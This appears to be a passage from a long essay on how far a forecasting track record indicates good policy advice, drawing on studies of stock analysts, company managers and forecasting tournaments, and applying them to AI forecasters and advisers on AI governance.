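Forecasting skill should carry over to advice unusually well for stock analysts. If a company is going to earn more than investors expect, its shares are probably worth buying, so the recommendation follows closely from the forecast. Feedback arrives within months. The analyst's employer has already chosen which companies to cover, the options are a short scale from "strong buy" to "sell", and everyone agrees that the aim is to make money. The analyst also rarely has to predict the effect of an action, since buying some shares does not change what the company earns. A minister's adviser, by contrast, has to help decide which problems to address, devise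 options, weigh disputed aims and predict what each option would do.

The result is limited even for investors, because Loh and Mian measured accuracy and profit over the same period. They warn that their method does not use past accuracy to predict future profit. An analyst with no skill who happened to be optimistic about a company that then did well would score highly on both measures that year. An investor also has to pick an analyst before knowing who will turn out to be accurate.

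Hall and Tacon (2010), in *Forecast accuracy and stock recommendations*, tested whether investors could profit by following the analysts who had been most accurate in a previous year. Accuracy persisted to some degree, but not enough to make the analysts' later recommendations profitable. Choosing analysts who had done well on both accuracy and profit did not help either. Whatever their forecasting ability, analysts favoured shares that had been rising and were expensive relative to the company's assets, which may have made their advice worse.

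*Projected Earnings Accuracy and Profitability of Stock Recommendations* (Hess, Kreutzmann and Pucker, 2011), a third study, found a way to make the record useful by separating "able" analysts from "lucky" ones. An analyst who is always gloomy, for example, will top the accuracy rankings in the year a recession strikes but should not be trusted the year after. The study therefore combined past accuracy with signs of expertise, such as how long analysts had followed a company, how many other companies they covered, how often they revised their forecasts and how large their employer was. Past accuracy alone again failed to identify good advice. With the combined measure, investors who followed the able analysts' "strong buy" recommendations between 1994 and 2007 would have earned 8.6% a year more than the risk justified. The same recommendations from the analysts with the poorest predicted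 accuracy would have earned them no extra return.

The able analysts' earnings forecasts were only about 1.2 cents more accurate on average than those of the less able group. Hess and colleagues conclude that general ability mattered more than this small difference in accuracy. If so, a good forecasting record is useful mainly as evidence of general ability, and an employer should look for other evidence of it too.

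Employers seem to give more weight to analysts' forecasts than to their recommendations. According to *Does Forecast Accuracy Matter to Security Analysts?*, analysts were more likely to leave their jobs if they were less accurate than their peers, but the profitability of their recommendations made no detectable difference. This may be sensible, because a year's profits are mostly luck. In Loh and Mian's draft, an analyst whose recommendations did 10 percentage points better than others' in one year could expect to do less than one point better in the next.

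Accuracy can also mislead when most of the money depends on rare events. *Accuracy versus Profitability* (Batchelor, 2011) describes financial forecasters whose accuracy was inversely related to their value to clients, and distinguishes ordinary small movements from occasional large ones. A forecaster can have the lowest average error by being slightly more accurate in normal times and still miss the crash. Licensing AI is similar, since the harm that would justify requiring a licence may come from a single unusual event.

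### Managers who forecast their own company's earnings

Company managers do more of what a strategic adviser does. They look for firms to buy, decide what to pay and choose which factories to build, and many publish forecasts of their own company's earnings. Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues (2013), in *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions*, measured how accurate managers' forecasts had been in the three years before they bought another company. When the more accurate managers made a purchase, share prices reacted better to the announcement, operating results were better afterwards, and the buyers were less likely to write down the value of what they had bought or to sell it off.

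This is better evidence than the original analyst study because the forecasts came before the decisions. It also covers more of what advising involves, since managers have to identify their options rather than predict which of three given companies will grow fastest. Goodman and colleagues recognised that earnings forecasts might reflect only a short-term skill, with little relevance to investments that take years to pay off, but they still found the link. It also held for spending on buildings and equipment, where accurate forecasters spent closer to what a statistical model predicted from their investment opportunities.

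The link could still have other causes. A well-run company has good internal accounts, which help its managers forecast and invest. Some managers may also adjust their spending or accounts to hit a published forecast, which makes them look more accurate than they are. The researchers allowed for several such explanations, but a comparison of existing companies cannot rule them all out. The cause matters less for choosing an adviser than for science, but it still matters, because an adviser who looked good thanks to a former employer's excellent staff may do worse alone at a ministry.

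Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2018), in *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy*, studied firms' forecasts of the whole economy. Accuracy was more strongly related to performance in firms whose business depended more on the state of the economy, as one would expect if accurate forecasts help firms make better decisions. But more productive and older firms also forecast better, which the researchers take as a sign that forecasting ability accompanies good management and experience.

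### What written explanations reveal

Many advisers have no forecasting record, but nearly all explain their views in writing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations can be used to identify good forecasters. They took 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, each with a written reason, and had the language model GPT-4o check every explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning. They expected some patterns, such as using statistics from similar past cases, to be good signs, and others, such as extreme confidence or relying on gut feeling, to be bad ones. A statistical model then weighted the patterns and combined them into one score.

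An explanation's score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Averaging a person's scores over at least ten explanations in a season evens out much of the luck, and that average had a correlation of 0.51 with the person's accuracy. A minister who reads only one memo has to rely on the weaker correlation.

The score was better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. When the researchers sorted people into nine equal groups by their explanations, accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third highest to the highest. Explanations are therefore more useful for ruling out candidates than for choosing the best one.

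Human readers were less reliable judges than the language model. During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the explanations for usefulness. Their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's score on the same explanations. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. The readers also hardly penalised extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs. Officials who prefer the longer and more confident of two memos may be making the same mistakes.

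People did better in a later experiment, where they rated how helpful an explanation was for revising their own forecast. Their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the model's score did (0.19 against 0.16), but the model's score still better predicted which forecasters were accurate overall (0.46 against 0.33).

Karvetski and colleagues suggest adapting the method to policy briefs. With the model they used, it costs less than a cent per explanation. But they chose the weights to predict forecasting accuracy, so a brief could score well by giving careful reasons for its forecast of AI progress while leaving out the best policy. To test for that, researchers would need briefs already graded as advice.

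### The updating rule

All this evidence suggests that a good forecasting record should raise trust in an adviser somewhat, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. The record is an imperfect measure of forecasting skill, and forecasting skill is an imperfect guide to the quality of advice, so the adviser's expected advantage shrinks twice. It depends on three numbers:

- *z* is how far the adviser's record is above the average adviser's, in standard deviations. A *z* of 2 means roughly the top 2%, which was the Good Judgment Project's cut-off for superforecasters.
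- *ρ* is the reliability of the record, meaning the share of the variation between records that comes from lasting differences in skill instead of luck.
- *r* is the correlation between true forecasting skill and the quality of advice.

An adviser with a record of *z* has an expected forecasting skill of √*ρ* × *z* standard deviations above average. Multiplying by *r* gives the advice:

expected quality of advice = *r* × √*ρ* × *z*

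Suppose *r* is 0.4, *ρ* is 0.64 and *z* is 2. The expected quality of advice is 0.4 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.64 standard deviations above average. The best estimate is therefore that this exceptional forecaster is only a moderately good adviser.

This calculation assumes that the quality of advice follows a bell curve. The record explains a share (*r*√*ρ*)² of the variation in quality, here about 10%, which leaves a variance of 0.90 around this person's estimate of 0.64. The quality of a randomly chosen adviser has a variance of 1. The difference between the two therefore has an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of √1.90, or 1.38, so this person would give better advice than the random adviser about 68% of the time.

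The value of 0.4 for *r* is an assumption. Nobody has measured *r* for AI governance, because that would require scoring the advice as well as the forecasts. A cautious minister should try other values:

| Assumed *r* | Expected quality of advice | Chance of beating a randomly chosen adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 81% |

If *r* is 0.1, choosing a superforecaster is only a little better than choosing an adviser by coin toss. If *r* is 0.7, the record is a very good reason to hire someone, though a random adviser would still serve the minister better about one time in five.

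There is more evidence about the reliability, *ρ*. If skill is stable and luck is independent between periods, the correlation between two equally long records equals their reliability. The Good Judgment Project's year-to-year correlation of 0.65 therefore supports a value close to 0.64. Karvetski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between seasons, but their measure also rewarded people for answering more questions, so diligence probably accounts for part of that correlation.

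Other records are less reliable. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied 326 volunteers in a later IARPA competition and compared their accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve with that on the next 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they adjusted for difficulty and timing. If *ρ* is 0.36, the adviser's expected advantage falls from 0.64 to 0.48, and the chance of beating a random adviser falls from 68% to 63%. Even a perfectly reliable record would raise that chance only to 72%, so collecting more forecasts from an adviser helps less than finding out *r*.

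Himmelstein and colleagues found that until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their future accuracy better than their accuracy so far did. Someone who keeps updating a forecast is probably taking the question seriously, and this is visible long before enough questions have resolved to judge their accuracy. A minister could therefore learn more about a new adviser by asking how often they revise their views than by counting their early successes.

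Small differences between good records matter little. If one candidate's record is 2 standard deviations above average and another's is 1, then with *r* at 0.4 and *ρ* at 0.64, the first would give better advice about 59% of the time. Other evidence of quality, such as a sample of the candidates' previous policy work, could easily outweigh that advantage.

The minister should also measure *z* against the realistic candidates for the job. A superforecaster is far above the average tournament volunteer but may be only slightly above the other candidates on a shortlist of experienced analysts. The rule also assumes that each step up in forecasting skill improves advice by the same amount. If weak forecasting can make advice bad but excellent forecasting can't make up for other flaws in it, a below-average record should lower trust by more than a record equally far above average raises it.

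The same reasoning helps explain why investors could not profit from analysts' past accuracy. Investors see only the results of advice, which depend on luck as well as the advice's quality. In Loh and Mian's draft, about 7.5% of an analyst's advantage in one year carried over to the next, which suggests that a year's returns have a reliability of roughly 0.075. With *r* at 0.4 and *ρ* at 0.64, the correlation between the forecasting record and the next year's returns would be 0.4 × 0.8 × √0.075, or about 0.09. So Hall and Tacon's disappointing result does not prove that accurate forecasters give no better advice. A minister who sees one licensing law succeed or fail will learn even less about the adviser who recommended it.

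### When the record is more relevant

The value of *r* depends on what the minister wants from the adviser. It should be highest when the advice follows almost directly from forecasts like the ones in the record. Suppose the government has already prepared a licence and needs a monthly forecast of whether AI models will pass a set capability level within half a year. That is close to a tournament question, so 0.7 might be reasonable. If the minister instead asks what the government should do about AI, the adviser has to frame the problem and find the options before any forecast is useful, and 0.1 might be nearer the truth. These values are guesses, but it is fairly certain that the first should be higher. Stock recommendations are near the high end of this range. The firms in Tanaka and colleagues' study fit the same pattern, since accuracy about the economy mattered most to firms whose business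 depended on the economy.

*r* should also be higher when the forecasts and the advice concern the same subject. Goodman and colleagues found that managers' forecasting accuracy better predicted how investors would receive an acquisition when the target was in the buyer's industry, or when the two companies' share prices had tended to move together. A manager who understands one steelmaker's costs and customers can use that knowledge to value another steelmaker, but it helps less in valuing a software firm. Likewise, a record of forecasting elections and wars may be little evidence that someone understands how AI companies work, and superforecasters have underestimated progress in AI.

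A forecasting record is also weaker evidence of long-term judgment, because most scored questions resolve within a year, while a licensing law may last for decades and its main effects may come late. The evidence from managers is mildly encouraging, since those who forecast the next year's earnings more accurately also made better investments over much longer periods. But those managers were each dealing with one company in an industry they knew, whereas an adviser on AI has to think about technologies and companies that may not exist yet.

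Tournament competitors seldom write their own questions, so their records usually don't show how well they frame a decision. This matters little if the minister's staff have already framed the decision and drawn up good options, because the adviser only has to fill in the probabilities. If the adviser must also frame the decision, a record is more relevant when the adviser wrote the questions in it and other people found the answers useful. But people who write their own questions can choose easy ones, so the minister would need to see the questions as well as the score.

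### Whether the evidence carries over to AI systems

All of these studies looked at human forecasters. Mellers and colleagues summarise earlier findings that superforecasters succeed because they are more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, put in more effort, have practised, and worked in lively teams. Most of these qualities would also help with other parts of giving advice. People therefore seldom become excellent at forecasting without being good at much else, which is part of the reason to trust a human forecaster's advice.

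A company can improve an AI forecaster's record by training a language model on thousands of questions with known answers and rewarding it for a low Brier score, by adding better search tools, or by averaging the answers of several models. Each of these can improve the record without improving the system's ability to think of a policy or notice a badly framed question. So two AI forecasters built on the same language model could have very different records and give equally good advice.

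This would lower *r*. Suppose *r* would be 0.4 if AI systems differed only in the abilities that also vary among people. Now suppose that specialised training and tools add three times as much variance in forecasting skill as all other causes together, without affecting the rest of advice. The total variance is then four times as large and the standard deviation twice as large, so *r* falls to 0.2. An AI system can answer so many questions that *ρ* may be close to 1, but that does not offset the lower *r*. With *z* at 2, the system's expected quality of advice is 0.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.64 for the human forecaster, and the system has about a 61% chance of giving better advice than a randomly chosen AI adviser.

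The argument is weaker when AI forecasters differ in general ability. Newer, more capable language models are usually better at many tasks, including forecasting and policy analysis. If a minister compares this year's best forecaster with a model from three years ago, the better record probably does indicate better advice. The argument is stronger when the minister chooses between systems released at about the same time, because differences in tools and specialised training are likely to account for more of the gap in forecasting. The strategy-game experiment by Li and colleagues was a small comparison of this kind, and the best forecaster of the four AI advisers gave the worst advice.

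The laboratory tests that distinguish superforecasters from other people would be little help in choosing between AI systems. Any leading language model can solve the breast cancer problem, a textbook example. Developers can also train for coherence separately, as Yamin and colleagues did when they taught small models to act on their own probabilities. Explanations pose a similar difficulty. The weights Karvetski and colleagues used come from human writing, in which careful reasoning takes effort. A language model can produce any number of statistics, caveats and counterarguments, whether or not they affected its forecast.

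An AI system's record also reflects a particular combination of model, instructions and search tools. If the company replaces the model, or a ministry uses the same model without the tools, the old record may no longer apply. People change more slowly, and the person advising the minister is the same one who made the forecasts.

On the other hand, an AI adviser is much easier to test on the advice itself. A ministry could give a system a hundred past policy problems with the background papers but not the decisions, and have experts grade the options it suggests without knowing where they came from. It could also rewrite the same problem with a misleading frame and see how often the system objects. A human adviser would not agree to so many tests, and would remember earlier versions of a problem. If the experts grade well, the results would be a better basis for trust than a forecasting record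 multiplied by a guess at *r*. Running the same tests on a range of AI systems that also have forecasting records would provide a first measurement of *r*.

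## Where a forecasting record is mistaken for strategic judgment

Few ministries run tests like these, so people usually judge advisers by visible successes, such as a high rank in a tournament or one famous prediction. These successes are some evidence of good judgment, but they are easy to overrate. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because the adviser got a forecast wrong.

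### Using a general record for questions about AI

Someone who forecasts wars and elections well may not forecast AI well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a good test. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

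| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Errors of this size can change advice. In the minister's example, the trigger option is better than no rule when the chance of fast progress is above 11%. An adviser who said 9.7% would recommend no rule, and one who said 24.6% would recommend the trigger.

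The superforecasters have a reasonable defence. The four results all depended on the general pace of AI progress, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. Hadshar notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One team also acknowledged that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

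Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and again the experts were further off. A minister who looked only at the superforecasters' overall score would not see that they seem to expect new technology to arrive slowly, which helped their accuracy on hydrogen and hurt it on AI.

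Experts are not a safe substitute either. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran contests on forecasting AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and accounts differ on who did worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either. A minister should therefore ask for the trend line before paying for anything more elaborate.

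A record on short-term questions is even weaker evidence of how well someone judges long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A minister therefore can't yet use forecasting records to choose between those views, which differ widely. In another project, a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group of worried experts put it at 20%.

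### Forecasters who got AI about right

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. For its survey about 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| What they forecast | Level when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
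| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
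| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too optimistic on a third. They did worse on what happened outside the laboratory. They estimated revenue at just over half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, and they expected public concern to rise much more than it did. OpenAI had rated the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons as "medium". The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating to "high", which it did.

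Benchmark scores matter to a minister's licensing decision mainly as signs of how AI will affect people, and those effects were harder to forecast than the scores. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also did about as well as people who expected it later, so their accuracy over a year didn't indicate which group had the better view of the next ten years.

### The 5% forecast and the fine print

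According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it the same day. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, solved a second problem on 20 November by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several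 proof-checking programs.

Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this failure proves little by itself. The result also surprised the people who built the system, which had been in training only since late August. OpenAI set it to work on all six open problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). But most of the earlier misses were in the same direction, and together they are a good reason to think forecasters' estimates of AI progress are probably too low. It is hard to say by how much, and a fixed upward correction would have made the AI Digest forecasts of software and maths scores worse.

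Another forecast about the same prizes will probably score very well, yet it could still have misled a minister. In Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Problem by 2027. For the forecast, a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland says that finding this detail was "super satisfying" because it let him lower his forecast almost to zero and improve his Brier score.

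He was right to do so, since forecasters should answer the question as written. The September proof cannot meet the two-year rule before 2028, so his 2% should have a squared error of 0.0004. But a minister who saw only "2% by 2027" would have concluded that AI was far from this level of mathematics, which it reached in 2026. Mayland did not believe this himself. He gave 40% for 2030, twice his panel's median, and thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

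A forecast can depend as much on the question's wording as on who makes it. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system working independently would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer, from only 17 people, was December 2035. They may have chosen dates that far away partly because they doubted AI could solve the problem sooner, and partly because they doubted it would work independently or get the proof into a journal by then. An adviser who passes on such a forecast should say which part of the question makes the event unlikely.

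### One bold prediction that came true

Mayland's most important evidence was a statement at the start of 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced the proof after about 20 months. This does not establish that Hassabis predicts AI progress better than the forecasters, or that governments should listen to him on AI more generally.

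In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, extreme events are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single striking fact predict them often and are sometimes right.

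Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions, and a surprise happens in five of them. These numbers are invented.

| | Careful forecaster | Rash forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Times they predict a surprise | 2 | 40 |
| Surprises they predict correctly | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 36 |
| Surprises they miss | 4 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 5 | 37 |

The rash forecaster makes seven times as many mistakes as the careful one but has four times as many famous successes. If the two types are equally common, four out of five people who have just made a successful bold prediction are rash.

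Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a *Harvard Business Review* interview, Denrell (2013) says that the economist who correctly predicted the most extreme events, six of them, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist came closest to the actual result in the last period because he expected high inflation when most did not. He said he got the idea from a jeans maker in California who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 pairs. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

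A critic at Daily Speculations objects that the field data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the researchers used an unfamiliar measure of accuracy. Three calm years are a poor test of people who specialise in predicting upheavals. But the experiments and the arithmetic don't depend on those years, so the general warning still applies even if the size of the effect is uncertain.

People can also have other good reasons to listen to bold forecasters. In the example, someone who considers a missed surprise more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm does better with the rash forecaster, despite that forecaster's many mistakes. A minister might well see a missed AI disaster that way. If a miss is more than 59 times as bad, the minister should ignore both forecasters and always take precautions. The careful forecaster's advantage also depends on the prevailing view being roughly right.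 Where most people have been too cautious in their predictions for years, as with AI, someone who keeps predicting more than they do may be correcting their error.

Hassabis based his prediction on what he knew his company's systems could do, which is a good reason to take his next statement about AI and mathematics seriously. But he also runs a company that benefits from high expectations. A minister would need to see all of Hassabis's dated predictions, including the forgotten ones, to tell insight from optimism. Even if every prediction had been correct, the minister would have little evidence about whether Hassabis could design a licence.

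### Past predictions as support for a plan

Kokotajlo has a much longer list. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's progress. When *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, its website introduced him as a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier predictions had held up well. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the 2021 story with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

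Many of Kokotajlo's predictions were right. He expected that by 2025 the excitement would move from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, often with several copies checking one another, which is a fair description of today's AI agents. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He also foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he put them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

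He also wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so effective that by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West would be using separate versions of the internet. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he says the effect of AI propaganda is hard to measure.

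Most of his best predictions were about how the technology would develop, and his largest miss was about how companies, parties and the public would respond to it. Plan A depends heavily on such responses, since China must accept a treaty, companies must obey it and voters must support it for years. His record therefore supports the claim that powerful AI is coming more strongly than it supports claims about what a treaty would achieve. The chip restrictions are an important exception, since he predicted a clash between the two governments that would have to agree to the treaty.

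Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also looks a little more impressive than it should, because people reread it for how much came true, and few reread the scenarios that failed. One commenter on *AI 2027* wondered whether the best-informed people of the time would have seen the 2021 essay as the standard forecast. If so, Kokotajlo deserves credit for being one of them, but less for unusual foresight. He says that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that his claims about chip factories were too vague to score properly.

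Still, there are good reasons to cite his record. *AI 2027* is mainly a forecast, and a forecaster's past forecasts are the right thing to check before reading it. The essay made many predictions, so its success is not a single lucky hit of the sort Denrell and Fang describe. His team also grades its own forecasts in public. In February 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In the comments on that exercise at the AI Futures Project, one of the scenario's authors argued that this might be too harsh, because the team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers when it wrote the scenario, so some real progress since then didn't show up in the grades.

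The mistake lies only in treating a forecasting record as evidence for the treaty. The AI Futures Project publishes its recommendation separately from its forecast, which makes the mistake easier to avoid, but a politician who hears that "the man who predicted 2026" wants a deal with China will probably not separate the recommendation from the forecast.

The essay does contain some evidence of strategic judgment that no forecasting score would measure. While writing it, Kokotajlo asked how chatbots would come to describe themselves and their place in the world, and how people and chatbots would come to explain what chatbots want. He says nobody had asked this at the time, and that he thought of it only because his story had reached that point. He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, get confusing results and then argue about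 them, which happened often in 2025. Noticing such questions years ahead is useful to a minister even if the answers turn out to be wrong.

### Success in research

People also mistake research skill for strategic judgment. A leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their answers, complained about this in a forum post. After talks about technical work, audiences ask whether the field will make AI safe, or whether the work matters if some companies ignore safety. The researcher enjoys trying to answer but thinks people take the answers far too seriously.

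The researcher's main argument is that experiments on a model soon show whether a research idea was wrong, while claims about what will matter when AI becomes much more powerful get almost no such correction. A person can therefore excel at research and hold bad opinions about strategy for years without finding out. Strategy also requires knowledge of politics and economics, which nobody checks when hiring an interpretability researcher. For these reasons, the researcher regards research success as real but weak evidence of strategic skill. Ground-breaking work is better evidence, especially if someone has done it more than once, though it shows an ability to pursue ambitious goals more than an ability to choose the right ones.

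The same argument applies to forecasters, who get quick corrections on their forecasts but almost none on their policy advice.

Several replies disagreed. One commenter, who works in AI policy, agreed about interpretability but thought that other research, such as work on AI's effects on society, gives slower feedback and so trains people better for strategy. The commenter suggested looking for people who had influenced important policies or had spotted a missing idea years before others saw that it mattered. The researcher answered that many influential politicians are incompetent, and that spotting something early is just an unusually important kind of good forecast. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that Brier scores don't measure that kind of forecast.

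Both are partly right. Seeing early that something will matter does involve a prediction. But a tournament could have tested that prediction only if its organisers had known to include a question about it, and then they would already have had the insight.

Other commenters defended the audiences. One thought that a layperson has no better option than to trust a respected researcher, because even other researchers can't reliably tell who is good at strategy. Another argued that people question a prominent researcher to learn what insiders at the leading companies are thinking, not because they mistake the researcher for a strategist. The commenter added that people ask film stars about geopolitics too. Wanting to know what insiders think is a sensible reason to ask, but it becomes a problem when the listener later repeats the answer as an expert judgment.

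The most practical reply was that trusting everyone less need not change whom one listens to. If every adviser is less reliable than the minister thought, the same adviser may still be the best, but the minister should be less certain and should prefer policies that work under several advisers' views. The researcher had no great answer when asked how to find good strategists. The best signs the researcher knew of were a record of non-obvious predictions, a coherent picture of the world, and a history of holding views that the researcher once dismissed and later came to accept. Two of these three signs are forms of forecasting record, so even a critic of undue trust relies on forecasting records when there is nothing better.

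### Rejecting advice because a forecast failed

The AI Futures Project's plan depends much more on how hard powerful AI is to control and whether China would keep a deal than on AI arriving in exactly 2027, so the February estimate of 65% is not a good reason to dismiss everything the project recommends. If AI is developing more slowly than in the scenario, governments have more time to negotiate, which makes the plan a little easier to carry out.

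A simple way to check is to replace the failed forecast with the correct figure and see whether the recommendation changes. Suppose an adviser put the chance of fast progress at 50%, when 20% would have been right. The forecast was bad, but the trigger option is best at both figures, so the minister should still have taken the advice.

A prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor could soon provide a harder case. They wrote that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do and people are already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten calls this a great test case and expects a fairly clear answer by about August 2027. AI forecasters have now roughly caught up with the best people, which is consistent with the prediction, but the prediction will have failed if AI forecasters become far better than people.

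That failure should count against advice that relies on the same theory. If people turn out to be far from the limit in forecasting, they may be far from it in other skills, and the pair's view that ordinary safeguards will be enough would be harder to trust. The failure should not count against the pair's support for independent audits and whistleblower protection, which people with the opposite view of AI also want. People who lose faith in an adviser after a failed forecast are partly right, because the forecast and the advice may rest on the same flawed view of the world.

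### The forecast of a treaty with China

The two AI forecasters in the Astral Codex Ten post, from FutureSearch and Preseen, put the chance of a cryptographically verified US-China treaty to slow AI at only 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had just put its money and energy into securing such a treaty. In August 2026, after what the post calls an "uh oh" moment, Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at.

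One reason for this is that forecasters build their records by predicting events that happen within a year or so and resemble past events, and nobody has signed a treaty like this one. Another is that AI experts, including people in Alexander's movement, have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will advance, they may also underestimate how alarmed governments will become.

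But the known errors are about technology, and a treaty is a political event, the kind of question on which superforecasters earned their reputation. A forecast outside the tested range is also more likely to be wrong in either direction, which justifies more uncertainty rather than a higher probability. Earlier in the same post, Alexander had asked the two systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, and Alexander was impressed by how well they agreed. That question was also long-range and unusual, but Alexander raised the objection about range only when the answer was unwelcome.

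The argument is respectable, but it looks like motivated reasoning, and Alexander partly admits this. After worrying that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, Alexander concedes that it is "a bad look" to reject them "the first time they really challenge my worldview". A fairer response would have been to keep the estimate low, widen the range around it and ask the systems what made the treaty unlikely. If most of the doubt was about the cryptographic checks, for example, a treaty with human inspectors might have had a much better chance.

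Alexander didn't need to reject the number in order to keep supporting the treaty, because a low probability doesn't by itself make a goal a waste of effort. What matters is how much the effort changes the probability:

value of a campaign = (chance with it − chance without it) × value of the treaty − cost of the campaign

Suppose the treaty would be worth 1,000 units and the campaign costs 4. If the campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 0.5% to 1%, it gains 5 units and is just worthwhile. If the chance would have been 0.9% anyway, raising it to 1% gains only 1 unit, which is less than the campaign costs. Campaigning for a treaty with a 60% chance of success would be worse than either if the treaty were just as likely without the campaign, because the campaign would gain nothing.

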